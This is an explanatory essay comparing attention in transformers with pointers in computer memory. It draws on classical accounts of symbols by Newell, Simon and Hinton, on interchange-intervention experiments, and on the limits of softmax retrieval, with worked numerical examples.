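# Attention, pointers and variable binding in neural networks

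## The parts of a transformer and of a computer's memory

Attention is the operation that carries information from one word of a text to another inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The network compares a vector computed at one word with vectors computed at other words, and retrieves information from the words whose vectors match well. A computer program does something that looks similar when it follows a pointer, a stored number that gives the location of another piece of data. This similarity is relevant to an old dispute about variable binding, the ability to attach an arbitrary value to a variable. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) traces that dispute to the debate between classicists, who explain thought by operations on symbols, and connectionists, who explain it by neural networks.

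The meanings of the words are not enough to answer the question in "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves jam?" The text "Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie" uses exactly the same words, but there the answer is Ann. The connection between "Pete" and "jam" holds only within this one text, so a system that answers such questions reliably has to link the two words while it processes the text, and then use the link to get from one to the other. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of how language models retrieve linked words, uses similar sentences, such as "Tim loves tea" with the question "Who loves tea?"

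### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The split can look arbitrary. For example, "Ralph" is often one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. The original transformer, built for translation, used 512 numbers per token (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*).

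At this stage the two occurrences of "jam" in the example have identical vectors, so word order has to be encoded separately. Vaswani and colleagues did this by adding a different pattern of sine and cosine values to the vector at each position. Other designs add position information later, when attention compares vectors.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original design's encoder and six in its decoder, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector it starts from. Each adds its result:

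new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. At any position it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Earlier layers affect later ones through the stream, which does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. A single attention head, the unit described below, often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. The stream at "jam" therefore has room for the identity of the word, its place in the sentence and something about the words before it, each in different directions of the same vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Pete" can get the highest probability only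 if information that identifies "Pete" has reached that position by then.

Language models produce text from left to right, and a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this in their decoder, the half of the network that writes the output, with a mask that gives later positions a weight of zero. *Mixing Mechanisms* points out that in "Tim loves tea", the model therefore cannot copy "tea" backwards into the stream at "Tim". Nothing at "Tim" can record what Tim loves, but information about "Tim" can travel forward to "tea".

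### The attention formula

At each position, attention computes three vectors from the residual stream by multiplying it with three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The query represents what the position needs from elsewhere. The key is what other positions can match it on, and the value is what it hands over when they do. Vaswani and colleagues stack the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices Q, K and V and write the whole operation as

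softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point in similar directions. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one.

Suppose the query at the end of the question is (2, 2, 0, 0) and we consider only three earlier positions. Here d is 4 and its square root is 2.

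| Position | Key | Dot product | Scaled score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jam | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.936 | (10, 0) |
| pie | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.047 | (0, 10) |
| loves | (0, 0, 3, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.017 | (10, 10) |

Softmax turns the scaled scores of 4, 1 and 0 into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 58.3. The weights are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The output is the weighted sum of the values, 0.936 × (10, 0) + 0.047 × (0, 10) + 0.017 × (10, 10), or about (9.5, 0.6). This is close to the value at "jam" but not equal to it, because softmax gives every unmasked position a weight above zero.

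Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a useful range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so longer vectors produce larger scores. Large scores push softmax towards giving nearly all the weight to one position. Without the scaling, the scores 8, 2 and 0 in the example would give "jam" a weight of 0.997. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the gradients, the signals by which a network learns, then become extremely small.

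One set of these matrices makes up one attention head. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, each with its own projections to 64 dimensions, because a single head would average together information that needs to be treated separately. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer operate independently and that their outputs are added together in the residual stream.

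### The matching half and the copying half of a head

The weights of a head divide cleanly into two groups. The query and key matrices determine where the head takes its material from. The value matrix determines what it takes, together with an output matrix, W_O, that converts the result back to the width of the residual stream. Let x_t be the stream at the receiving position and x_s the stream at a source position. Before scaling, the score between them is

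x_tᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s

and the source's contribution, before the head multiplies it by its weight, is

W_O W_V x_s

The score depends on the product of the query and key matrices, while the contribution depends on a separate product of the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues call these products the QK circuit and the OV circuit; "matching half" and "copying half" are plainer names. Their thought experiment separates the two halves by running a model once to record every head's attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In attention-only models, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because all the matching happened in the first run.

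Separating matching from copying causes errors, which are easiest to see in a model with a single attention layer. Elhage and colleagues consider a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Such a head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Its matching half attends to "keep" (gives it weight) from both "in" and "at". Its copying half then uses only "keep", not "in" or "at", so it promotes "mind" and "bay" together. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the heads they examined. Most heads in their one-layer models did something simpler and raised the probability of the token they attended to. By one summary measure, 10 out of 12 heads were copying in this sense.

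From the second layer on, a head computes its queries and keys from a stream to which earlier heads have added information, so the match can depend on more than the word at that position. In the jam example, an early head could copy information about "Pete" to the neighbouring "jam", and a later head at the end of the question could then match on "jam" and fetch that information. The architecture permits this route and others, and only experiments can show which of them a trained model uses.

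### Addresses, pointers and variables

A computer's memory is a long row of cells. Each cell holds a number, and each has a number of its own, its address, by which the machine finds it. The manual for the programming language C from GNU, a free-software project, defines a pointer value as "the numeric address of data in memory". Dereferencing a pointer means getting the data at that address. C writes `&i` for the address of `i` and `*ptr` for the data that `ptr` points to. An example in GNU's *Dereferencing Pointers* comes down to three lines once its declarations are gone:

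```
ptr = &i;
i = 5;
return *ptr;
```

Suppose `i` occupies cell 1000 and `ptr` occupies cell 2000. The first line puts the number 1000 into cell 2000. The second puts 5 into cell 1000. To run the third, the machine reads cell 2000, finds 1000 there, goes to cell 1000 and returns 5.

In the example, `ptr` is set before `i` contains 5, but the program still returns 5 because `ptr` stores the address of `i`, not its value. If a later line set `i` to 7, `*ptr` would give 7 with no change to `ptr`. If the program instead made an ordinary copy, `j = i`, while `i` was 5, `j` would stay 5 even if `i` changed later.

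The address 1000 also doesn't resemble the number 5 stored there. The machine gets from one to the other only because its hardware goes to the cell with that address. An address that is off by one leads to a different cell, whose contents may be unrelated. A pointer is thus a small item that gives access to something kept elsewhere, which is close to what classical AI meant by a symbol.

A program variable such as `i` is a name that the machine resolves to a memory cell. Wu and colleagues describe variables in classical computers as addresses of the memory locations that hold their values. They explain that this separates the procedure from the values, so the same procedure can run on any input. The instruction `i + 1` works whether cell 1000 contains 5 or 5,000. Assigning a value to `i` is the standard example of variable binding, but researchers disagree about how much of this a system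 must reproduce for the term to apply.

### Interchange interventions

An engineer can look up which cell in a computer's memory belongs to `i`, but a trained transformer has no such directory. Training sets the weights, and the residual stream at any position is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers. A common way to look for information in these numbers is to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some fact, such as who loves jam, from an internal vector. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) object that a probe detects only correlation, and they construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

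Their alternative, the interchange intervention, tests whether the network uses the information. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal vector from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the computation continue. In their simplest illustration, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds the first two and holds their sum at a certain location. The experimenter runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the vector at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. The correct sums for the two inputs are 6 and 15, so an output of 12 is strong evidence for the hypothesis.

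The same procedure works on the jam question. The base text is "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves jam?", and the model answers "Pete". The source text is "Eve loves jam, Tom loves pie. Who loves jam?", and the model answers "Eve". Halfway up the layers, the experimenter replaces the base text's residual stream vector at the last position with the one from the source text. The model's answer then depends on what the new vector contributes at that point.

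| What the swapped vector contributes | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | Pete |
| The name of the person | Eve |
| The person's place in the order of names | Ann |

"Ann" follows in the last case because the vector from the source text marks the first person, who is Ann in the base text. If the source text had been "Ann loves jam, Pete loves pie", we could not have told whether the vector marks the name or the order, because either would lead to "Ann".

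Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied the technique to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. In one example, the model is asked what Bob believes about a bottle, but the story mentions only David and Carla, and the model answers "unknown". They replaced the vectors at the position of "David" with those from a version of the story in which Bob fills the bottle with beer, and the answer changed to "beer". They call the base input "original" and the source input "counterfactual". The procedure is also known as "activation patching". They measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the altered model gives the output the hypothesis predicts.

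Swapping a whole vector transfers everything in it, including material that has nothing to do with the hypothesis. Experimenters can narrow the swap to a subspace, meaning a chosen set of directions within the vector. If P is the matrix that keeps those directions and removes the rest, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, the new vector is

h_new = P h_source + (I − P) h_base

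Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give the general theory behind both versions in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that researchers can measure and set every variable in a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Even so, if the answer stays the same after a swap, the vector may be irrelevant, or the model may have a second copy of its information at a position the experimenter didn't change.

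## Symbols as a means of reaching what is stored elsewhere

In the C example, the machine uses the number 1000 in one cell to find the number 5 in another. Classical AI, the tradition that built intelligent programs from explicit symbols and rules, modeled its idea of a symbol on this arrangement. On that view, a pattern is a symbol if a system can use it to get to something else, regardless of what the pattern looks like or whether it means anything to a human reader.

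### Designation and list processing

The definition goes back to Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of AI research at Carnegie Mellon University. Their paper, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, describes a type of machine that they call a physical symbol system. Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are groups of symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. It also has processes that create, copy, change and destroy expressions.

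For Newell and Simon, an expression designates an object if it allows the system either to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on it. In both cases the system gains access to the object through the expression, which they call "the essence of designation". If the object is a process that the system can carry out, the system can interpret the expression. Newell and Simon also require that a symbol can designate any expression, so the symbol itself does not determine in advance what it designates.

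By their account, this idea came after the computer. The machine that Alan Turing described in the 1930s reads and writes strings of zeros and ones that designate nothing. The machines of the 1940s kept programs in the same memory as data, but the notion of designation was still missing. Designation came in 1956 with list processing, a style of programming in which lists hold the addresses of other lists.

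Suppose a program stores "Pete loves jam" in this way. The list for the sentence contains three addresses, which lead to a list about Pete, a list about loving and a list about jam. The list about Pete may contain the address of a list about his sister. If Pete moves house, the program changes only his list, and every other list that contains the address of Pete's list leads to the new information. Newell and Simon recall that colleagues used to ask which list finally held the data. The colleagues found it strange that there were only symbols, which designated further structures of symbols.

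Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will prove, when analyzed, to be a physical symbol system. If so, a neural network that reasons well must contain patterns that give access to other patterns, however little its hardware resembles a computer's memory. They offered this as a hypothesis that evidence could refute. They supported it partly by arguing that nobody had worked out a rival theory in comparable detail, but that argument no longer holds now that neural networks perform many of the same tasks.

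### Access at a distance

Newell's *Physical symbol systems* (1980), as quoted in Augusto's *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems* (2021), makes designation relative to a process: X designates Y relative to a process P if P's behaviour depends on Y when P takes X as input. In the C example, X is the number 1000 and Y is the contents of cell 1000. If P is dereferencing, its result changes with the contents of the cell, so 1000 designates those contents relative to P. If P is adding one, the result is 1001 whatever the cell contains, so 1000 designates nothing in the cell relative to that process. To tell whether a pattern is a symbol, we therefore have to know what the rest of the system does with it.

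The model system in Newell's paper has a memory, a control unit, an input, an output and a set of operators, including one called Assign. Assigning a symbol ties it to an entity, as the line `ptr = &i` does in C, and so gives access to that entity. Newell regarded this access as a limited ability that supports a much more general one. A system can build and store an expression that depends on an entity, and a process can act on the expression later, when the entity itself may be out of reach. He thought Lisp, a programming language built around lists, came close to a pure symbol system. In a passage that Port reprints in *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, Newell complained that his colleagues treated such languages as mere tools.

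Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) argue in *Symbolic architectures for cognition* that a system needs access to structures stored elsewhere because a computation cannot have all its material in one place when it starts. The system would already have to have done the computation to know exactly which material it will use. It therefore has to fetch structures from distant, or "distal", parts of memory as the need arises. This requires a pattern where the work is going on, a path that the pattern opens to the distal structure, and a path by which the contents of that structure come back. Newell and colleagues add that opening the path may involve searching the memory. Their definition therefore covers retrieval by content as well as by location number.

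They distinguish a symbol from a symbol token, which is one occurrence of the symbol in a structure. If cells 2000 and 3000 both contain the number 1000, they hold two tokens of one symbol. These tokens are unrelated to the tokens of a language model. Newell kept this account in his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). Augusto's summary, adapted from the book, again defines symbols as patterns that provide access to distal structures.

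The 1989 chapter describes functions and leaves the mechanisms open. Newell and colleagues had seen very different computers perform the same functions, and they expected the brain's circuits to perform them quite differently from a digital machine. A transformer has no numbered memory cells, but it can still meet this definition if one pattern in the network gives access to another, for instance when a query matches a key and retrieves the associated value.

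### A small representation of a fuller one

Geoffrey Hinton, a leading connectionist, adapted the definition to neural networks in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks* (1988). He was answering a sceptic who wanted to see how a network could represent a complicated meaning, such as that of a sentence about a student who seems more at ease with her fellow students than with her adviser. Such a meaning has several parts, each with parts of its own. In Hinton's version, which he credits to conversations with Newell, a symbol is a small representation of an object that provides a "remote access" path to a fuller representation of it.

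Hinton's model is the record, a data structure in languages such as Pascal. A record has a fixed set of fields, which he also calls slots or roles, and each field contains a pointer to whatever fills it. One of his example sentences is "Bill was annoyed that John disliked Mary". A record for the whole sentence could have three fields, for the feeling, the person who has it and its cause. The third field would contain the address of another record, with fields for "disliked", "John" and "Mary".

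The addresses keep the outer record small. If it contained the inner record in full, it would grow with every level of embedding. A record with three fields, each filled by a complete three-field record, has nine entries, and two more levels of embedding would bring the total to 81. With addresses, every record has three entries however many levels the sentence has, so the representation of the whole need not be larger than that of one of its parts.

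The disadvantage is that a conventional computer can follow only one pointer at a time, because its addressing mechanism accepts one address and fetches the contents of that cell. To get from the outer record to Mary, the machine has to go to the inner record, read its third field and then go to the address it finds there. Hinton describes this as a consequence of the von Neumann bottleneck, named after the mathematician associated with the standard design of computers. He notes that the Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the 1980s, could follow many pointers at once, but that its routing was slow.

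An ordinary address doesn't resemble its object, so the machine has to follow the pointer to learn anything about the object. Hinton describes a small exception. If a machine keeps one type of data in the top half of its memory and another type in the bottom half, the first bit of each address shows the type, and a program can check it without following the pointer. Further bits could carry more information about the object. Hinton calls a symbol of this kind a "reduced description" of its object.

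He concludes that patterns of activity in a neural network should both give access to fuller representations and carry enough information that the network rarely needs that access, perhaps a few times per second. The network could do most of its work on the reduced descriptions, with many units adjusting to one another in parallel until they fit together. This suits the brain because its elements are slow but richly connected.

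Four familiar items show how access and description can vary separately.

| Item | How it gives access | What it reveals by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Memory address | The hardware goes to the cell | Nothing about the contents |
| Address whose first bit marks the type | The hardware goes to the cell | The type of data |
| Library call number | A reader goes to the shelf | The subject of the book |
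| Thumbnail on a screen | A click opens the full picture | Much of what the picture shows |

All four meet Hinton's definition, but the last two depend on arrangements that can fail. In the Dewey Decimal system, a call number that begins with 51 belongs to a book on mathematics. If someone puts the book on the wrong shelf, the number still gives the subject but no longer leads to the book. A thumbnail printed on paper still shows what the picture looks like but can't be used to open it. A search engine that compares images could use the printed thumbnail to find the original, and the thumbnail would again be a symbol for that process.

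A reduced description is partly a copy, so it can go out of date, as `j` did in the C example. If someone edits the full picture and nobody updates the thumbnail, the thumbnail shows the old version. The more a network relies on such descriptions, the more it matters whether they are up to date.

### Three ways to fit wholes and parts into a network

Hinton compares three designs for representing a hierarchy in a fixed set of units, using the example of a network by Rumelhart and McClelland that recognises four-letter words. In the simplest design, the connections act as pointers between letters and words. A data record in a computer distinguishes the part (the letter H), the whole (the word) and the role (first letter), because the role is the field that contains the pointer. A connection between two units has no such field, so the network needs a separate unit for H in each of the four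 positions and has to repeat all its information about the shape of an H four times.

In return, the network can check all four positions at once. Repetition is tolerable in a shallow hierarchy such as letters and words, but it becomes a problem when, for example, a picture on the wall of a room shows another room. The network should be able to represent the pictured room with as many units as the real one and apply the same knowledge to both. With dedicated units, it would need a second copy of all its knowledge about rooms.

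In the next design, the network applies a single letter recogniser to one position at a time. Additional machinery selects the features of one letter, feeds them to the recogniser and keeps track of where the letter is in the word. Units for "H as first letter" remain, but they only store results. Hinton argues that a network whose knowledge lies in its connections must either use one module repeatedly, which is slow, or use many modules at once, which duplicates the knowledge. He suggests letting the slow recogniser train the fast, parallel ones. Transformers can apply the same matrices at every position in parallel because they run on computers, where weights are numbers that a program can reuse.

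Hinton's third design also shares units between levels, so the network works like a window that moves up and down the hierarchy. While it processes the whole sentence about Bill, the clause "John disliked Mary" occupies only the units for one role, in the form of a reduced description. When the network processes the clause itself, a full description occupies all the main units. The clause therefore has two patterns of activity that may have no active units in common.

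To go down a level, the network expands the reduced description into the full one, which Hinton equates with following a pointer. He admits that this is slow and cumbersome. Going back up is harder, because the full description of the sentence is no longer in the main units and the network has to recover it from a memory that it can search by content. This memory could be a separate group of units that holds earlier patterns, or a second, temporary weight on each connection that changes quickly and then decays towards zero. Hinton mentions his unpublished simulations from 1973, in which such weights allowed a network to return to a half-finished procedure after running the same procedure on a smaller part of the task. Otherwise he does not test the design, so the paper shows what reduced descriptions would have to do but does not establish that a network can learn them for sentences.

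### Five properties, and two networks that each had some of them

*Symbol Structures in Connectionist Networks* (Touretzky and Derthick, 1987) lists five properties of an ideal symbol structure and compares conventional computers with two networks. One of the networks, BoltzCONS, stores and changes structures of the kind used in Lisp.

| Property | Meaning | Lisp | BoltzCONS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | The symbol can appear in several places at once | Yes | Yes |
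| Meaningful | Similar things have similar patterns | No | No |
| Memorable | The system can store structures and retrieve them quickly by content | Stores easily, retrieves poorly | Yes |
| Malleable | An inexact match can succeed | No | No |
| Modifiable | The system can build and change structures as it runs | Yes | Yes |

To represent "John loves Mary, but Mary only loves chocolate", a system must represent Mary as the one loved in the first part and the one who loves in the second. Lisp does this by copying the address of the symbol for Mary, but a network in which one fixed unit stands for Mary cannot do it. The term "meaningful" corresponds to reduced descriptions, an idea Touretzky and Derthick credit to Hinton. For instance, the pattern for a horse could include its hooves, mane and tail, but in less detail than the separate patterns for those parts. Touretzky and Derthick illustrate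 malleability with a question about a bird's nose. Birds have beaks, and a flexible system should find the beak because the patterns for nose and beak share many features.

BoltzCONS has a memory of 2,000 binary units. It stores each cell of a list as a triple made up of the cell's label and the contents of its two fields. Each triple corresponds to a pattern of about 28 active units, and the memory holds a whole structure by superimposing the patterns. If the cell labelled w contains A and x, the triple is (w, A, x). Given w in the first place, the network settles on this triple and returns A and x, which amounts to following a pointer. Given x in the last place, it settles on the same triple and returns w, the cell that points to x, so it has followed the pointer backwards. A conventional machine has no such operation and would have to search its memory for cells that contain x.

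Retrieval by content can also confuse similar items, a weakness that numbered cells do not have. If BoltzCONS stores many similar triples, such as (F, A, A), (F, A, B), (F, A, C) and (F, A, D), their patterns overlap with that of (F, A, W), and the memory may be unable to tell whether (F, A, W) is also stored. It can still reject an unrelated triple such as (G, K, Q).

The other network, micro-KLONE, had the two properties that BoltzCONS lacked, because its designers built knowledge about the subject into its patterns and connections. In one planned test, the network stores the facts that John is a computer scientist and that computer scientists have no hobbies, and is asked what John's hobby would be if he had one. Touretzky and Derthick hoped for the answer "computer science", since jobs and hobbies share many features. The same flexibility finds the beak, but here it would produce a guess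 about something the network has not stored. They thought the prospects of combining all five properties in one system were good, but neither of their networks did so.

In *How to Build a Brain* (2013), the theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith set out a model of the brain built around a form of reduced description that he calls a semantic pointer. A network produces one by compressing a longer vector, such as its response to an image, into a shorter one that keeps part of the information. Similar images get similar semantic pointers, so other parts of the system can compare them directly. When a task requires the missing detail, the network runs the compression in reverse. Unlike an address, which leads to the stored item itself, a semantic pointer leads to a reconstruction that may differ from the original. It still meets Hinton's definition, which requires a fuller representation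 of the same object but not a perfect one.

### Access inside a system and reference to the world

All these examples concern access from one part of a system to another. A critic can object that this is not what we ordinarily mean by a symbol. The word "Paris" refers to a city, but following addresses in a computer's memory leads only to other places in that memory. Newell partly accepts this objection in *Physical symbol systems*, where he notes that his notion of a symbol is internal to the theory, so it is a hypothesis that it includes the symbols people use every day. Newell and colleagues state more explicitly that symbols provide representation within the system, while the system as a whole represents the external world.

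Under Newell and Simon's original definition, an expression can designate objects outside the symbol system as well as the system's own expressions. Suppose a camera shows a robot that a cat is on the mat, and the robot stores a record of this. An hour later, a program reads the record and steers the robot around the mat. The robot's behaviour depends, through the record, on where the cat was. By this definition, the record designates something outside the machine, even though the program fetched only a pattern in memory.

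This reply shows how internal access can contribute to reference, but dependence alone seems too weak to explain reference fully. If the robot misidentifies a shadow on camera as a cat, it stores the same record and avoids an empty mat. We would like to call this a false record about a cat, but the robot's behaviour depended on a shadow, and the definition gives no reason to say that the record was about a cat rather than the shadow.

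Attention can be compared to pointers without first settling whether a model's words refer to anything. In the jam example, Ann and Pete are invented, so their names refer to no one in the world. A model can still get from "jam" to "Pete", and Newell's and Hinton's definitions apply to that step either way.

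## How far an attention query behaves like a pointer

An attention head retrieves information roughly as a C program follows a pointer. The query corresponds to the pointer, each key to the address label on a stored item, and each value to that item's content. Taking the weighted sum of the values corresponds to the fetch. The table compares the earlier C program with the worked example in which a query at the end of "Who loves jam?" matches the key at "jam".

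| | C program | Attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | The number 1000 | The query (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| Address of the item | 1000, the number of the cell | The key (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| Content of the item | 5 | The value (10, 0) |
| Result of the fetch | 5 | (9.5, 0.6) |

*Attention as Binding* (2025) uses the same mapping, describing each row of the key matrix as an address and the corresponding row of the value matrix as content. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026), which tests several language models, treats queries as retrieval cues, keys as an index and values as the stored content.

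An attention query is more like the signal a processor sends to memory when it reads an address than like a stored pointer. A C pointer stays in memory until the program changes it, whereas a head computes its query for a single lookup and doesn't keep it afterwards. The counterpart of the stored pointer is the part of the residual stream that the query matrix turns into the query.

Some researchers apply the word "pointer" to the attention weights rather than the query. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Plug, Play, and Generalize*, call them "implicit pointers", since weights with nearly all their mass on one position pick out that position. In the mapping used here, the weights are the result of resolving the pointer.

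### Size and resemblance

A pointer should be small compared with what it leads to. A 10-bit address can reach any of 1,024 cells, whatever they contain. In the original transformer, a query is smaller than its target, with 64 numbers against 512 in the residual stream there. But the value that comes back also has only 64 numbers, so each head retrieves a partial view of its target, and getting more takes several heads. The query stays the same size whether the stream at the target represents a single word or a long clause, which is the property Hinton needed for nested structures. The attention weights lack this property because, as Le and colleagues point out, their number grows with the length of the input.

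An address in C also doesn't have to resemble its contents. Keys and values can be just as unrelated, because separate matrices compute them. According to *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025), this is the main advantage of the design, because a system can tune the keys for finding an item and the values for answering the question. In the jam example, the later head matches on "jam" and returns information about "Pete", though the two words aren't similar.

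A C program can store any data at any address, but a transformer computes each key by applying a key matrix, fixed after training, to the residual stream at that position. Positions with nearly identical residual streams therefore get nearly identical keys. The model can give an item an arbitrary label only if the residual stream at that item contains something arbitrary.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested labels of this kind by training a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) to read a collection of documents and a question, then write the four-digit code of the document that answers it. In one version, the codes numbered the documents in order. In another, each document got a random code that changed at every training step, so the code revealed nothing about its content or position. On 5,000 documents from MS MARCO,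 a collection of search questions and passages, the model gave the right document's code 15.0% of the time with random codes and almost never with sequential ones. The model had trained on only 256 documents at a time, so with sequential codes, training never included the higher codes. With random codes, the model had to learn to use whatever code a document had, as a C program does with addresses.

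### Finding by content and finding by location

Attention retrieves items by their content, whereas computer memory normally retrieves them by their location. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) illustrates retrieval by content with a person who recalls someone from the description "an actor, intelligent, a politician". People can often do this even when part of the description is wrong. It is hard for a conventional computer, which needs an item's address to retrieve it.

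A hash table, which Hinton and colleagues mention as "hash coding", is a middle case because it calculates an address from part of the content. Suppose a program numbers the letters from 1 to 26, adds up the letters of a name and uses the last digit of the total as a cell number. "Pete" gives 16 + 5 + 20 + 5 = 46, so the program stores Pete's details in cell 6. To find them again, it repeats the sum and goes straight to that cell. But if someone types "Peter", the sum is 64 and the program goes to cell 4. Like attention, the method starts from content, but it has no tolerance for errors. Hinton and colleagues explain that a description that may contain errors requires a search for the item that fits best.

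| | Numbered cells | Hash table | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A cell number | An exact name | A query vector |
| Method | Go to the cell | Calculate the cell number from the name | Compare the query with every key |
| Effect of a small error | Wrong cell | Usually the wrong cell | Often still the right item |
| If the item is missing | Returns whatever is in the cell | Can report that the name is absent | Returns a mixture of other items |

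A hash table can detect that a name is missing because it stores each name with its details and checks whether the stored name matches the requested one. Attention also compares the query with the keys, but only to set the weights, and no match is poor enough to count as a failure.

The brain seems closer to the last column. *Perspective* (2026), an article on content-addressable memory hardware, notes that researchers have found no RAM-like memory in the brain and that remembering starts from context and association.

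Retrieval by content is poorly suited to finding a variable whose content could be anything. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, give the example of a procedure that multiplies x by y. The two numbers can take any value, so the procedure can't search for them by value and needs a name or location for each. Graves and colleagues add, however, that retrieval by content is strictly more general than retrieval by location, because a cell's content can include its location.

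Positional encodings give a transformer arbitrary labels that content alone does not supply. If the residual stream at the third token contains a pattern for "third", the key can contain it too, and a query for "third" will match whatever word is there. Other designs encode the distance between two positions, so a head can attend to the previous token regardless of what it is. A transformer can also combine position and content in one query, for instance to find the nearest earlier occurrence of a name.

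A model may handle position labels badly if it never saw them in training, so Gollapudi and colleagues avoid large position numbers by restarting the count at every document. The third word of every document then has the same position label, and the model has to rely on content and the random codes to tell documents apart.

### How exact the fetch is

A memory chip returns the contents of one cell and nothing from its neighbours. Softmax always mixes in something from every position, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose there are n items. The target has a score of s + D after scaling, and the other n − 1 items all have a score of s. The weight of the target is

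e^(s+D) / (e^(s+D) + (n − 1)e^s) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−D))

The common score s cancels out, so only the lead D and the number of items matter. To find the lead that gives the target a weight w, we solve for D:

D = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

For a weight of 0.99, the last term is ln 99, or about 4.6. Every tenfold increase in the number of items raises the required lead by about 2.3.

| Number of items | Lead needed for a weight of 0.99 | Weight if the lead stays at 11.5 |
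|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 13.8 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 16.1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.4 | 0.09 |

The required lead grows slowly, but a trained model cannot increase its leads without limit. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that the weights must spread out as the number of items, n, grows. A model has a finite vocabulary and fixed matrices, so the scores in any head are bounded. If the gap between the lowest and highest possible scores is δ, no item can have a weight above e^δ / n, which falls towards zero as n grows.

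How soon this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's open models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores across all heads. The gap averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, with maximums of 14.78 and 32.74. Among 4,000 items, an item needs a lead of 12.9 to get a weight of 0.99, and its lead cannot exceed the gap. A head with the average gap therefore could not have given any item in the file that much weight, though the heads with the largest gaps could have. By the formula, a target with a lead of D keeps at least half the weight when there are up to e^D other items. That is about 340 items if the lead equals the average gap in Gemma 7B, and more than 100 trillion if it equals the largest, so the theorem sets no practical limit on the head with the largest gap. The small gaps in other heads don't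 prove that they were unable to pick out a single item, because many of them may not have needed to in that file.

The effect on a real retrieval task can be severe. When Gollapudi and colleagues increased the collection to 10,000 documents, about a million tokens, the correct document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual heads still ranked the correct document first more often than the model wrote that document's code. In pointer terms, the query often matched the right address, but the content it fetched was mostly the sum of small contributions from thousands of other documents.

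Because the lead required by the formula grows with the logarithm of n, one remedy is to multiply the model's scores by log n. Doing this and restricting some layers to the most promising documents raised the success rate on a million tokens of MS MARCO from 0.2% to 20.0%, close to the 20.2% achieved by a conventional search model built on the same network. Most answers were still wrong, but the collection was full of near misses chosen to be difficult.

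Another remedy is to return only the item with the highest score, which amounts to running softmax at a temperature of zero. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained a network to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16. With a soft reading of the comparisons, its accuracy fell to 42% on sets of 4,096. The same weights read at zero temperature gave the right answer on at least 99.96% of sets at every size, so the errors came from the soft reading rather than from the comparisons the network had learned.

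A hard reading can still return the wrong item if the scores rank the items incorrectly. Mohsenvand found that the scores of ordinary softmax networks trained on the same task were off by a few thousandths of the range of priorities. These errors made no difference among 16 items but changed which item won among thousands, where the best two are very close. Veličković and colleagues likewise warn that a temperature of zero can make a trained transformer less accurate, because the item with the top score may be the wrong one.

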